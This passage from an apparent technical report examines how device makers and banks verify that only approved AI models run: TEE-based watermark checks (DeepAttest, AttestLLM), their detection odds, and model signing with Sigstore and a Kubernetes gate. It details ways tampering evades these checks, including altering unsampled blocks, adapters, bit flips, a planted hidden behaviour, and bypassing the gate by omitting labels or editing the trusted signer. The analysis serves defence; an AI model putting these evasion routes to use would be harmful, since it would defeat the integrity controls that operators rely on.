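Marking did not visibly harm the models, and three improved slightly. The authors attribute the improvement to the extra term in the loss, since such terms can keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. The five additional epochs of training might also explain differences this small.

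To test whether the check detects tampering, the researchers added random noise to the weights of a marked layer, varying the strength of the noise and the share of weights it affected. Without noise, the bit error rate was zero and the model passed. Small amounts of noise were enough to cause errors. This is good evidence that the check detects random damage to the layers it reads, but the researchers did not add noise to the other layers.

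The added time and energy depend on how often the check runs. The triggers fire at irregular times, so the researchers assumed an average of one check for every 100 images. At that rate, the check increased the time per image by 7.2% on average and the energy by 4.1% on an ordinary desktop processor with SGX. On a graphics processor (GPU), the increases were 4.4% and 1.2%. The GPU figures come from a simulator, because no GPU with a TEE was available in 2019. The researchers built the simulator on a published design called Graviton, using an Nvidia RTX 2080 as the base and adding 300 megabytes of simulated secure memory.

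The added time varies widely between models around these averages. On the desktop processor, the check added only 0.7% for VGG16 and 1.9% for MobileNet, which implies about 13% on average for the two smallest models. A small model processes each image so quickly that the fixed time needed to enter the TEE is noticeable. Checking less often reduces the overhead in proportion, to 1.1% for CIFAR-WRN at one check per 800 images, but a substituted model could then process up to eight times as many images before the next scheduled check.

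The added time also depends on where the check runs. With the model on a GPU and the check in the desktop processor's SGX, it rose to 19.1% for VGG16 and 15.7% for MobileNet, because the weights had to travel between the two chips. With both on the simulated GPU, the added time was 1.3% for VGG16 and 1.8% for MobileNet. These low figures therefore depend on the GPU having its own TEE.

All these overheads are small compared with that of running a whole model in a TEE, which took 12.34 times as long as ordinary inference on the desktop processor. Slalom, an earlier system that keeps part of the calculation in the TEE and verifies the rest, took 1.72 times as long. But both approaches protect the calculation that produces the answer. DeepAttest gives a weaker guarantee because it examines the stored weights only from time to time. The researchers describe the methods as solutions to different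 problems.

### What the check can miss

Roughly nine-tenths of each test model was unmarked, so the check never read it. The memory trigger may detect a change in an unmarked layer, but it then starts the same check, which reads the marked layers, finds the fingerprint intact and lets the model continue. Repeating the check doesn't help unless the tampering spreads to a marked layer, because the check reads the same layers every time. The maker can mark more layers, but this makes the check slower.

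Chen and colleagues argue that forging a fingerprint is impractical, but they don't test this experimentally. To give an unapproved model the right fingerprint, an attacker would need the marking method, the secret matrices, the device's code and the memory addresses of the marked weights, and they reason that finding all of these by brute force would take far too much computation. The marking method is in the published paper, so the protection depends on the other three staying secret. A TEE might leak those secrets, and brute force is the least promising way for an attacker to discover them.

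The researchers acknowledge this dependence on the TEE. In 2019 they noted that SGX was vulnerable to attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour, and cited defences developed by others. In 2023, Chen and colleagues described the consequences: a leaked fingerprint would help a forger, and a slowed timer would make checks less frequent.

The paper covers false rejection in less depth. Its tests show that an unmodified marked model passes, but it does not report what happens when a customer fine-tunes the model or compresses it to save memory. Either would change the averages from which the check recovers the fingerprint, and because the check tolerates no errors, one flipped bit would stop a model that the customer had paid for. A device maker might welcome that, since it forces customers to return for every new version, but it would be a serious drawback for the bank in section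 2, which adapts models to its own letters.

### Later developments

The timer was the first part to become unavailable. SGX had no trusted clock, so Intel supplied one through a separate engine with its own firmware. *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, an Intel support note last reviewed in 2021, states that Intel removed this service from all Linux platforms, starting with version 2.9 of its development kit. DeepAttest's prototype ran in SCONE, a system for Linux. Intel suggests fetching the time from an external source through the untrusted part of the application, but an attacker who controls the normal world could delay or block the request. This matters most in the worst of the three situations, where the timer is the only trigger left.

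Intel also dropped SGX from its newer chips for personal computers. According to TechSpot's *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security*, the ninth and tenth generations of Core processors were the last to support it. The desktop machine used in the 2019 tests has no direct successor on which the tests could be repeated.

The survey *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (2020) objects to the cost of DeepAttest and similar schemes, since they all require special hardware such as a TEE. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that DeepAttest could work without one. Recovering the fingerprint consists mainly of two matrix multiplications, which an untrusted processor could do if the results were verified with Freivalds' algorithm. The algorithm checks a product of two large matrices by multiplying both sides by a random vector, which takes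 far less work than repeating the multiplication. Chen and colleagues reported no experiments on this suggestion, and some trusted component would still have to keep the device's code secret, verify the results and stop the model.

Tamper detection may not need a learned fingerprint. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021), from the same laboratory, is designed to detect attacks that flip a few bits of a model in memory, which can be enough to make a classifier worse than random guessing. DeepAttest's shuffling handles such small changes badly. While the model runs, HASHTAG computes an 8-bit hash of the most vulnerable layers, reading the weights in a secret order, and compares it with a hash made before delivery. Changing one weight in a hashed layer always alters the hash, but changing several weights in the same layer leaves it the same by chance about once in 256 cases.

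In tests against a leading bit-flipping attack, Javaheripi and Koushanfar's method detected every attack without a false alarm and added less than 1% to the running time on a small GPU. It needs no fine-tuning and does not change the model's accuracy. Like DeepAttest, it reads only chosen layers, but it alerts the user instead of stopping the model. It also needs a new set of stored hashes for every version of a model. A DeepAttest fingerprint can stay the same across versions if the marked layers keep their shape, so a device maker could issue an updated model without changing anything in the TEE. This is an advantage for a company that wants to approve models over many years, but the 2019 DeepAttest paper does not compare its fingerprint with a hash of the same layers.

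The most pointed criticism comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose group includes Farinaz Koushanfar, one of DeepAttest's creators. They left DeepAttest out of their experimental comparison because it was built for SGX, while most phones and similar devices have Arm processors. The 2019 paper claims that the method suits any TEE, including Arm's TrustZone, but its tests covered only SGX and the simulated GPU. DeepAttest marks a trained model by fine-tuning it for five epochs, so Zhang and colleagues are wrong to object that it marks a network while training it from scratch, which would be impractical for a language model. Their doubt about scale is still reasonable, because five passes through the training data, repeated for every device, would take far more computation for a model with billions of weights than for any of the four image models.

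## Does watermark checking work for large language models on a device?

AttestLLM, a prototype by Zhang and colleagues, applies DeepAttest's idea to language models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. It recognised every marked model in its tests and slowed text generation by less than 10%. This kind of check should quickly stop a reseller who replaces the whole model, but it is much less likely to detect a change to one or two parts of the approved model. The latest version of the paper also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the operating system, which is a strong assumption when the attacker has the device.

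### More weights than the secure memory can hold

DeepAttest copies the marked weights into secure memory, but TrustZone's 10 to 32 megabytes are far too little for those of a large language model. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take 7.5 gigabytes, even at 8 bits per weight. Most of these weights are in 32 similar layers called transformer blocks, each of which takes about 200 megabytes.

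A manufacturer can't easily set aside more secure memory. TrustZone protects only a few regions, and each must be one continuous block of physical memory. Permanently reserving 8 gigabytes would leave only half of a 16-gigabyte phone's memory for other apps. Reserving it on demand is slow because the operating system first has to move any data already stored there. Wu and colleagues found that this took 6.44 seconds on a development board with half its memory in use, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation of the same size.

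AttestLLM instead checks a few blocks at a time in its TEE, an isolated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software on the real one). A small privileged program, the hypervisor, keeps the ordinary operating system out of the virtual machine's memory. In the first version of the paper, from September 2025, the virtual machine had 512 megabytes of memory. That is enough for two of the Llama model's 8-bit blocks, but a check examines four, so the blocks have to be loaded in turn.

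### A mark in every block

Each transformer block receives a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, combines them with its weights, and passes a new list to the next block. AttestLLM's watermark is in the activations that a block produces for a secret set of texts, not in the weights, so the gate has to run the block to read it.

Before delivery, the vendor runs 64 secret texts through the model and saves the activations that enter each block. To check block 20, the TEE gives it the saved input, multiplies the output by a secret projection matrix, as in DeepAttest, and reads the bits. The TEE doesn't have to run the 19 earlier blocks, which makes the method practical in so little memory.

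Some blocks tolerate changes better than others. The vendor therefore runs ordinary web text through the model, notes the largest activation in each block, and puts fewer bits in blocks with high peaks, which tend to matter more to the model's quality. If the whole signature has *B* bits, the model has *L* blocks, and *a*ᵢ is the peak in block *i*, that block receives

Bᵢ = B · (1/aᵢ) / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/a_L)

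bits. With three blocks whose peaks are 2, 4 and 4, a 60-bit signature would divide into 30, 15 and 15.

The vendor then trains each block to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |Wᵢ · Mᵢ′(Aᵢ₋₁) − sᵢ| + α · ‖Mᵢ′ − Mᵢ‖²

Here Mᵢ is the original block, Mᵢ′ the marked one, Aᵢ₋₁ the saved input, Wᵢ the projection matrix and sᵢ the block's part of the signature. The first term measures how far the decoded values are from the right bits. The second penalises changes to the block's original weights, with the strength of the penalty, α, set to 0.001. Training adjusts both the block and the projection matrix, so part of the fit may come from the secret key instead of the model.

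Phones usually run quantized models, in which each weight can take only 256 values at 8 bits, or 16 at 4 bits. Rounding the weights can flip watermark bits, so AttestLLM marks each block both before and after quantization. Before quantization, it uses ordinary training for 20 passes. Afterwards, ordinary training can't be used because the weights can move only in steps. Instead, the vendor nudges a few weights in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the two losses, and moves the weights in the direction that gave the lower loss.

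The first version of the paper tested each stage alone on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Marking only before quantization left 97.19% of the bits readable, so the gate would have blocked the vendor's own model. Marking only afterwards kept every bit readable but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, to 10.84, compared with 9.91 with both stages.

The procedure needs 64 texts, whereas DeepAttest needed five passes through the training data. This smaller requirement removes much of the doubt about marking a language model for each device.

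### Checking during a conversation

When the device starts, its hardware verifies the boot software and the operating system's kernel, and reserves memory for the TEE. While the model writes, a check proceeds as follows:

1. A trusted timer in the TEE calls for a check.
2. The TEE chooses *k* of the model's *L* blocks at random.
3. The normal world places these blocks in a read-only area, and the TEE copies them into its own memory.
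4. The TEE decrypts the saved activations, runs the blocks on them and reads the bits.
5. If every bit matches, the model keeps running. At the first mismatch, the TEE abandons the check, raises an alert and resets the device.

The reset, which DeepAttest lacked, makes a false alarm very disruptive, since one wrong bit restarts the whole phone. The TEE also aborts the application if the normal world doesn't respond in time, so the vendor has to choose a time limit that a busy phone can meet.

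The paper is inconsistent about the second step. In the workflow description, the normal world samples the blocks, but in the security discussion, the TEE chooses them. The step offers protection only if the TEE chooses, because an attacker who chose the blocks could pick untouched ones.

### The chance of missing an altered block

Checking a sample is much faster than checking everything, but the sample may miss the blocks that someone has changed. Suppose an attacker has altered *t* of the *L* blocks. The TEE can choose *k* blocks in C(L, k) different ways, and C(L−t, k) of these include no altered block. The chance that one round misses all the alterations is the second number divided by the first. If each of *r* rounds draws a fresh sample, the attacker evades them all with probability

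P = [C(L−t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

The 3-billion-parameter Llama has 28 blocks (*L*), and the TEE samples two of them (*k*) in each round. If two blocks have been altered, 325 of the 378 possible samples include neither, so one round misses the change 86% of the time. At one check every 100 tokens, a 1,000-token conversation has ten rounds, and the chance that all ten miss the change is 0.86 to the tenth power, or about 0.22. For Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model with 40 blocks of which the TEE samples six, that chance is about 0.037. Zhang and colleagues give both results. The other entries in the table follow from the same formula.

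| Altered blocks | 28 blocks, 2 sampled | 32 blocks, 4 sampled | 40 blocks, 6 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 26% | 20% |
| 2 | 22% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

These are the chances of escaping detection in one conversation. After ten conversations of the same length, the 22% chance falls to about three in ten million. Repeated checks will eventually find the altered blocks, but the device may already have written several harmful answers by then. If the attacker replaces every block, every sample contains an altered block, so the formula gives a zero chance of escape from the first round.

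The vendor can check less often to save time. With one check every 500 tokens, a 1,000-token conversation is checked only twice, and two altered blocks in the smaller Llama would go undetected 74% of the time. With one every 50 tokens, they would go undetected about 5% of the time.

All these figures assume that an altered block always fails when the TEE tests it. But the test reads only a few bits from a block's response to 64 texts, and a small alteration may not flip any of them. The saved inputs and the projection matrix also stay the same between rounds, so a block that passes once will pass every time. In practice, *t* therefore counts only the blocks in which at least one bit has flipped. If there are none, repeating the check will never find the alteration.

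### Results on six models

The tests covered three Llama 3 models, two Qwen3 models and Phi-4, each in a 4-bit and an 8-bit version. The TEE read 100% of the signature from all twelve versions. The table gives the perplexities from the first version of the paper. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Blocks | Blocks sampled | 4-bit, before and after marking | 8-bit, before and after marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
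| Llama 3 1B | 16 | 2 | 10.84, 10.92 | 9.88, 9.92 |
| Llama 3 3B | 28 | 2 | 8.22, 8.24 | 7.88, 7.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4 | 6.64, 6.66 | 6.36, 6.37 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 4 | 14.88, 15.07 | 13.82, 13.72 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 4 | 9.98, 9.96 | 9.63, 9.62 |
| Phi-4 15B | 40 | 6 | 6.78, 6.85 | 6.75, 6.76 |

Watermarking hardly affected the models. The first version reports average losses of 0.62% in perplexity and 0.09% in accuracy at 4 bits, and of 0.07% and 0.15% at 8 bits. Adding up the individual results shows that the two 8-bit figures are actually slight improvements. Differences this small are probably noise.

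The latest version reports 9.3% extra time per token for 4-bit models and 8.3% for 8-bit models, about half the 19.6% and 16.8% in the first version. Most of the extra time goes into running the sampled blocks and reading their bits. In the first version's tests, copying and decryption took about a tenth of the time for each check.

Zhang and colleagues compare this with running the whole model inside the TEE in pieces small enough to fit. In the latest version, that method adds 472.8% to the time per token at 4 bits and 626.3% at 8 bits, so each token takes about six or seven times as long.

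### An unauthorised model with 78% of the right bits

The first version also tested replacing the approved model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, with an unauthorised one. The replacement had the same architecture but was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It matched 78.47% of the signature, and the gate refused it because the rule requires every bit to match.

That score is worryingly high for a model without the mark, since random bits would match only about half the time. The most likely explanation is that two related models respond similarly to the same texts. The projection matrix may also contribute, because a matrix trained to turn the approved model's activations into the right bits will partly succeed with similar activations from another model. The vendor therefore needs a strict threshold, as a policy that tolerated a quarter of the bits being wrong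 would have admitted the unauthorised model.

The safety of the strict rule depends on how many bits each round tests. The first version gives the signature's length as 20 bits but doesn't make clear whether this is the total or the number per block. The latest version multiplies 20 by the number of blocks, so the average is 20 bits per block and the Llama model has 640 in all. The earlier results fit this reading. The 97.19% score in the quantization test matches 311 of 320 bits, which is the total for that model's 16 blocks, whereas a 20-bit signature could only give scores in steps of 5%.

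These probabilities are calculated from the published score and are not results from the paper. If each bit of the unauthorised model matches independently with probability 0.7847, all 20 bits of a block match with probability 0.7847^20, or about 0.8%. All 40 bits of two blocks would match about once in 16,000 rounds, and all 80 bits of the four blocks that the TEE samples from this model would match about four times in a billion. If there were only 20 bits in total, four blocks would contain just two or three of them, and the unauthorised model would pass a round more than half the time.

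But the bits are probably not independent. Training on another model's outputs may change some blocks a lot and others hardly at all, and the average score doesn't show how the errors are distributed. In the worst case, the roughly 138 wrong bits would all be in seven blocks, leaving 25 that match perfectly. A sample of four would then miss the bad blocks 35% of the time, compared with four in a billion if the bits were independent. Ten rounds would reduce this to about three in 100,000. Repeated sampling protects the vendor reasonably well even in the worst case, but a single check at start-up would not. The score of every block would show which case is closer to the truth.

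A model more closely related to the approved one could do better on the watermark check than this one. The hardest case is the vendor's own watermarked model after a little further training, because it starts with every watermark bit correct.

### Adapters and the operating system

Someone can also change what a model does by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the originals. People commonly use adapters to fit a model to a new task with little compute. An adapter doesn't change the weights that the TEE checks, so the original blocks still pass the test.

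*LineageMark* (2026) gives experimental evidence of this for another watermark, which records the successive contributors to a model in its weights. A 1.3-billion-parameter model carried four such marks, and all four were still completely readable after LoRA, the best-known kind of adapter, and after four other light adaptation methods. This is useful for tracing contributors, but it means that a valid mark at the gate does not rule out an adapter that changes the model's answers.

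Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and leave it to a separate defence. In the latest version, the hypervisor tracks the memory pages that belong to the language model's program and blocks execution if anything modifies them. This tracking is also meant to ensure that the model tested is the one in use. The first version relied on frequently rearranging the program's memory and on control-flow attestation, which checks whether a program follows its expected sequence of steps.

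The page tracking depends on the operating system to report which pages hold the weights, and the paper explicitly assumes that the operating system can be trusted. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the dishonest reseller, who has the device in hand and access to the normal world. Verified boot helps by ensuring that the device starts with a genuine kernel, but it doesn't protect the kernel afterwards. Wu and colleagues assume instead that an attacker may take over the kernel once the device is running. They note that Linux, on which Android relies, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. If an attacker controls the kernel, the watermark test may still work correctly, but its result is no longer strong evidence about the model that is answering the user.

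### Finding small changes

Two designs from 2026 aim to detect the alterations that sampling may miss. Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrustSeed* that spot checks are inadequate for language models, because the models are large and a tiny change can ruin them. In their tests, flipping one well-chosen bit made GPT-2 Medium useless, and flipping three reduced another model's accuracy from 94% to 50%. They also planted a hidden behaviour in a third model by changing 2% of its weights, without affecting its ordinary accuracy.

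TrustSeed keeps a trusted copy of the model on a server. The server sends the device's TEE a random token and a secret seed. The TEE uses the seed to temporarily alter several hundred weights, the device runs the altered model once on the token, and the TEE returns a hash of the final activations and output probabilities. The server does the same with its own copy and compares the hashes. The temporary changes prevent a device from storing correct answers in advance.

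TrustSeed detected every deliberate attack in the tests and was up to 127 times as fast as hashing the whole model. Random damage was harder to detect. A single flipped bit changed the result only about 70% of the time, and it took seven flips to reach 100%. The phone must also be able to reach the server, and both must compute exactly the same numbers, which different processors often do not. TrustSeed only reports tampering, so the device vendor would have to add something that stops the model.

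*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the check in the path between memory and the accelerator, to catch changes made after the model has loaded. It hides short check values, made with a secret key, in the lowest bits of the quantized weights. A guard circuit on the chip verifies these values every time it reads the weights, and keeps results on the chip until the full check has passed.

SILK's check covers every weight the accelerator reads, so an attacker gains nothing by altering only a few blocks. For a small Qwen model, SILK added 0.41% to the time for reading the weights, and its marks raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average in the 4-bit models tested. But chip makers would have to build the guard circuit into their chips, and the results come from a simulated design, whereas AttestLLM runs on an Arm device that people can already buy. Like a signature, SILK's check values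 also become invalid whenever the weights change, so a vendor has to embed them again for each new version.

### Running the whole model inside the TEE

AttestLLM's speed advantage depends on the comparison. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs an entire language model in TrustZone, where generating each token takes only 1.3% to 4.9% longer than in the normal world. That overhead is lower than AttestLLM's and far below the several hundred percent of AttestLLM's baseline. The wait for the first token grows by 5.2% to 28.3%.

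The system enlarges the secure memory as the model loads. A model always uses its weights in the same order, so the TEE can fetch and decrypt later blocks while computing with earlier ones. Phones normally reserve the NPU, a chip for neural networks, for the ordinary operating system, but this system lets the TEE take turns using it. The test board has the same mix of processor cores as the device in AttestLLM's first version, though the two groups used different software and workloads.

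Wu and colleagues reach a similar result with a hypervisor. Their system produces the first token on average ten times as fast as a simple TrustZone design, and other apps keep 97.2% of their normal performance. The very large overhead in AttestLLM's comparison comes from passing a model piece by piece through a very small secure memory, which newer systems no longer do.

These systems protect an approved model from theft, and Wu and colleagues' design also protects it from tampering while it runs. They don't stop a phone's owner from running a different model in the normal world, which is what AttestLLM's vendor wants to prevent. A vendor could pursue both goals by running its own model in the TEE and barring the normal world from running any other, but it would then need a way to recognise a language model among the phone's other programs.

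## How are model signatures checked when a server loads a model?

A bank that checks models on its own servers needs only digital signatures and ordinary software. It needs no watermark or special chip because, unlike a device maker, it doesn't have to enforce its policy on hardware that somebody else holds. The publisher has to sign the model, a program at the bank has to verify the signature, and something has to stop the model from running if verification fails. Signing and verifying are now fairly easy. Enforcement is less mature, and the best-documented enforcement tool for servers checks only programs whose descriptions specify that they should be checked.

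### One signature for a folder of files

A language model usually comes as a folder of files, and a change to any of them can change how the model behaves. In June 2025 an OpenSSF working group published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a common format for signing such folders. OMS uses the signed list of hashes described in section 1, which *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) calls a manifest. A single signature covers the whole manifest, and the signing tool saves both in a separate file, called a detached signature, leaving the model's own files unchanged.

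Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then combine signed files that don't belong together. The weights from one release and the tokenizer from another would both pass. Signing the whole folder as a single block would prevent this, but checking any part of a model would then require processing all of it. With a manifest, a server can check just the files it uses. CoSAI considers this important for hubs, which often store one model in several file formats. CoSAI also rejects putting the signature inside the model file, because each of those formats would have to change.

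Suppose the laboratory releases a model with three files, and one byte of the weights then changes on the bank's disk. The digests in this table are invented and shortened.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the file on disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c1e… | 9a40… | No |
| config.json | 03bd… | 03bd… | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | e58f… | e58f… | Yes |

The verifier first checks the signature on the manifest, which is still valid because the manifest is unchanged. It then hashes the three files, finds the mismatch and rejects the whole model. An attacker could put the new digest into the manifest and sign it with another key, so the bank has to specify whose signature the tool should accept. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main OMS tool, signing works with default settings but verification has "no sensible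 defaults".

Verification also fails if a file is missing. In Red Hat's demonstration, the tool reports a "Signature mismatch" after the configuration file is deleted from a signed IBM Granite model. Adding a file should cause the same failure, because the tool builds a new manifest from the folder and compares it with the signed one.

### Signing with an ordinary key

The laboratory can create a key pair with standard software, keep the private key and publish the other. If the model is in a folder named `letters-model`, one command signs it:

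`model_signing sign key letters-model --private_key key.priv`

The tool writes the detached signature to a file named `model.sig`. The bank downloads the model with this file and runs:

`model_signing verify key letters-model --signature model.sig --public_key key.pub`

The signature file can also hold a copy of the public key, but the bank should use one it obtained separately, as with the accelerator's key in section 2.

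A private key may stay in use for years, and anyone who steals it can sign anything in the laboratory's name until the laboratory's customers stop accepting the key. The tool can use a key that stays inside a hardware security device, which makes theft harder. No method of signing protects against tampering that happens before the signing. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders altered the software before the company signed it with its own key, which makes the attack a poor example of what a leaked key can lead to, though CoSAI cites it as one.

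### Signing with an identity

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, replaces the long-lived key with a login. Signing then takes five steps:

1. An engineer, or the automated pipeline that builds the model, logs in with an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider issues a token that states who has logged in.
2. The signing tool makes a new key pair. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity.
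3. The tool signs the manifest with the private key.
4. Rekor, a public log whose entries nobody is able to change or remove later, records the signature and the certificate.
5. The tool saves the manifest, the signature, the certificate and a proof of the log entry in the detached signature file.

The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. It will have expired by the time the bank checks the model, but the signature is still good because the time in the log entry shows that the laboratory signed while the certificate was valid.

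To verify the model, the bank states the identity it expects and the provider that should have confirmed it. It needs both because another provider might confirm the same e-mail address for somebody else. The identity can also belong to a pipeline. On GitHub, for example, it is the address of a build script on a particular branch. The bank can then accept only models that the laboratory's release script produced and refuse one that an employee signed by hand, although anyone who can edit the script can still change what it signs.

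If a rogue employee signs a model in the laboratory's name, the signature appears in the public log, where the laboratory can find it, whereas a thief who signs with an ordinary key leaves no such record. But the log doesn't block the false signature, and the bank would accept the rogue model until somebody noticed the entry and warned it. The protection therefore depends on signers watching the log for their own names, as Sigstore advises. Companies can also run a private copy of the whole system, but then fewer outsiders can see the log.

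OMS stores both kinds of signature in the same file structure, the Sigstore bundle, which can be confusing. For example, NVIDIA's signature files end in `.sigstore`, but customers verify them against NVIDIA's own certificate, without a login or public log.

### The gate in Kubernetes

The signing tool can report that a model has failed the check, but the bank has to act on the result. On servers that run Kubernetes, Sigstore's Model Validation Operator can do this automatically. A Kubernetes operator is a program that extends Kubernetes and applies settings chosen by an administrator.

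Understanding the check requires some other Kubernetes terms. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods, and the containers in a pod can share a storage area called a volume. A cluster is the set of machines that Kubernetes manages together. Administrators divide it into namespaces, perhaps one for each team.

The bank first copies the model and its signature file to a volume. It then creates a ModelValidation resource, a record that states where the model and signature are and who should have signed. After that, Sigstore describes the process as follows:

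1. An employee asks Kubernetes to create a pod for the program that answers letters. The pod's description includes a label, which is a short tag, asking for validation.
2. Before it creates the pod, Kubernetes sends the request to the operator's webhook, a service that can change such requests.
3. The webhook sees the label, finds the ModelValidation resource in the same namespace and adds a verification container to the pod. This is an init container, so the main program can't start until it has finished successfully.
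4. The verification container checks the signer and the signature, and then hashes the model's files.
5. If everything matches, the container exits and Kubernetes starts the letter program. With one changed byte in the weights, the container exits with an error and the letter program never starts.

The bank has to wait for this check because the container must read the entire model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a Llama 3.1 model of 131 gigabytes. Assuming a server can read and hash two gigabytes a second, checking this model would take about 66 seconds. The wait recurs whenever Kubernetes creates another pod for the model, including when it adds copies to handle a sudden rush of letters.

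Sigstore would prefer Kubernetes to reject the pod when it is requested, as it already can with unsigned container images. Moving the existing check to that point may not work for large models, because Kubernetes waits at most 30 seconds for a webhook to respond. Sigstore is therefore exploring a way to package models like container images, so that the webhook could verify a signed manifest without reading the weights. The software that later fetches the weights would still have to compare them with that manifest. Sigstore also wanted to rewrite its Python verifier in Go, the language Kubernetes is written in, and Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50910* (2026) announced a preview of a Go version in August.

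### How a model can escape the check

Red Hat promises in its product catalogue that with the operator "only models with proven authenticity and integrity are admitted into the cluster". This holds only if every pod that runs a model has the label. The webhook ignores pods without it, so an employee can bypass the check by leaving the label out, deliberately or by mistake. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod.

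An administrator can close this gap by adding Kyverno, a program that enforces rules about what may enter a cluster. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (Ayushi and Sharma, 2026), a conference talk by two Red Hat engineers, combines Kyverno with the operator to block workloads that refer to unsigned models. These workloads are hard to recognise because a pod's description need not indicate that the pod contains a model. One workable rule would require the label on every pod that requests a GPU, though a small model running on an ordinary processor would still get through.

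The ModelValidation resource is another weak point because anyone with permission to edit it can replace the laboratory's identity with their own, and the gate will then accept any model they have signed. The bank should therefore not give this permission to the people who deploy models.

The resource also names the folder to check, but the letter program separately sets which folder it loads from. If the two differ, whether through an attack or a typing error, the gate approves one model while the program runs another. The version Sigstore describes checks only models on mounted volumes, so it misses weights that a program downloads after starting. Checking models from registries and remote services was still on the project's roadmap.

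That version also allows only one ModelValidation resource per namespace, so two teams that share a namespace but use models from different publishers can't configure the gate with a separate signer for each. They could move to separate namespaces, or the bank could verify each model on arrival and sign it again with its own key. Re-signing would be simpler because every gate in the bank would then check for the same signer, but it would make the bank's key a very attractive target for attackers.

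Some files may be exempt from verification. The signing tool skips files that belong to Git, a system for tracking versions, and IBM instructs users of its Granite models to exclude two such items by name. These exemptions do little harm because the program that loads the model doesn't normally load anything from them. But if an employee excluded a whole subfolder to get rid of an error message, an attacker could put a file there without causing a mismatch, and the program might load it.

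Administrators also need to decide what Kubernetes does when the webhook is down. It can refuse to create new pods, in which case a webhook fault can stop the bank from starting its letter service, or it can create them without the check. A bank that wants its policy enforced even during an outage should choose refusal and run more than one copy of the webhook.

Even when all these settings are correct, the verification container checks the model only before the program starts, so it does not detect later changes.

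### Signing, verifying and enforcing in 2026

Four companies' offerings show how unevenly the three jobs have advanced:

| | Signing | Verifying | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | All models NVIDIA has published there since March 2025 | Users run the open-source tool | None |
| IBM's Granite models | Yes, as an experimental feature | Users run the open-source tool | None |
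| Red Hat's Trusted Artifact Signer | Customers sign their own models | Customers run the tool, or the operator does | The operator, as a preview |
| Thistle's loader | The device's software supplier signs the model file | Automatic in programs that use the loader | The loader refuses to load the model |

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how customers can check a model for NIM, the company's packaged inference server. NIM automatically compares downloaded files with hashes it already has, but this doesn't show who published them. To verify the signature, the customer has to download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run a verification tool by hand. As written, the steps check a copy in a new folder, not the one NIM has loaded. A careful customer would run the tool on the server's own files and keep a trusted copy of the certificate instead of downloading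 it each time.

vLLM and KServe, two other widely used open-source systems for running models, appear to have no built-in signature check. Ayushi and Sharma told an audience in June 2026 that AI models, unlike container images, are almost never signed and verified. NVIDIA does sign models in its catalogue, but verification still seems rare. Publishers can add a signature automatically at release, while verification takes extra work from every user, most of whom will never see a model fail the check.

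Red Hat is the furthest along with enforcement, although its Model Validation Operator is still a preview, available for seven versions of OpenShift, Red Hat's edition of Kubernetes. The equivalent check for container images became generally available in version 1.4 of Trusted Artifact Signer. The status of the command-line tool is less clear, because *Chapter 1. Introduction* in Red Hat's release notes for version 1.4 still lists signing and verifying AI models as a Technology Preview, despite the April announcement of general availability.

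A similar check exists for small devices. The security company Thistle's *MemryX Accelerator* describes a loader for MemryX's accelerators, which are made for cameras, industrial machines and other equipment outside data centres. A developer replaces the usual loading command with Thistle's. The loader verifies the signature on the model file and passes the file to the accelerator only if the signature is valid. Otherwise, it raises an error.

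This check protects a device against a corrupted or malicious update, but the device's owner can bypass it. The application performs the check, not the chip, so a program that calls MemryX's own loading command avoids it. NXP's proposed accelerator would make the decision in hardware, so changing the application would have no effect on it.

With all these tools, quantizing a model or merging an adapter into it invalidates the laboratory's signature, as fine-tuning did in section 2. Ayushi and Sharma list both among the things that "still break". The bank can sign the adapted version itself, but its signature alone won't show that this version was derived from the laboratory's model.

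CoSAI would fix this with a chain of signatures, in which the bank signs a statement naming the original model and the laboratory signs one vouching for that original. It calls this the second of three levels of maturity, after basic signatures on files. At the third level, the signed statements also describe how the producer made and tested the model, and a gate can apply rules to them. The current OMS tools are mostly at the lowest level. Sigstore plans to add the contents of model cards, in which producers describe their models, but for now the signature covers only a list of files. A gate that relies on it can refuse a model from the wrong signer, but can't apply a rule about training data or test results.

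### Who has to be trusted

The cluster's administrator can remove the webhook, change the expected signer or start the program elsewhere. This is acceptable when the bank is protecting itself, because the administrator works for the bank. But this access makes a software gate nearly useless for a state or a model owner who wants to restrain the bank, because they would be relying on the bank to keep the gate in place.

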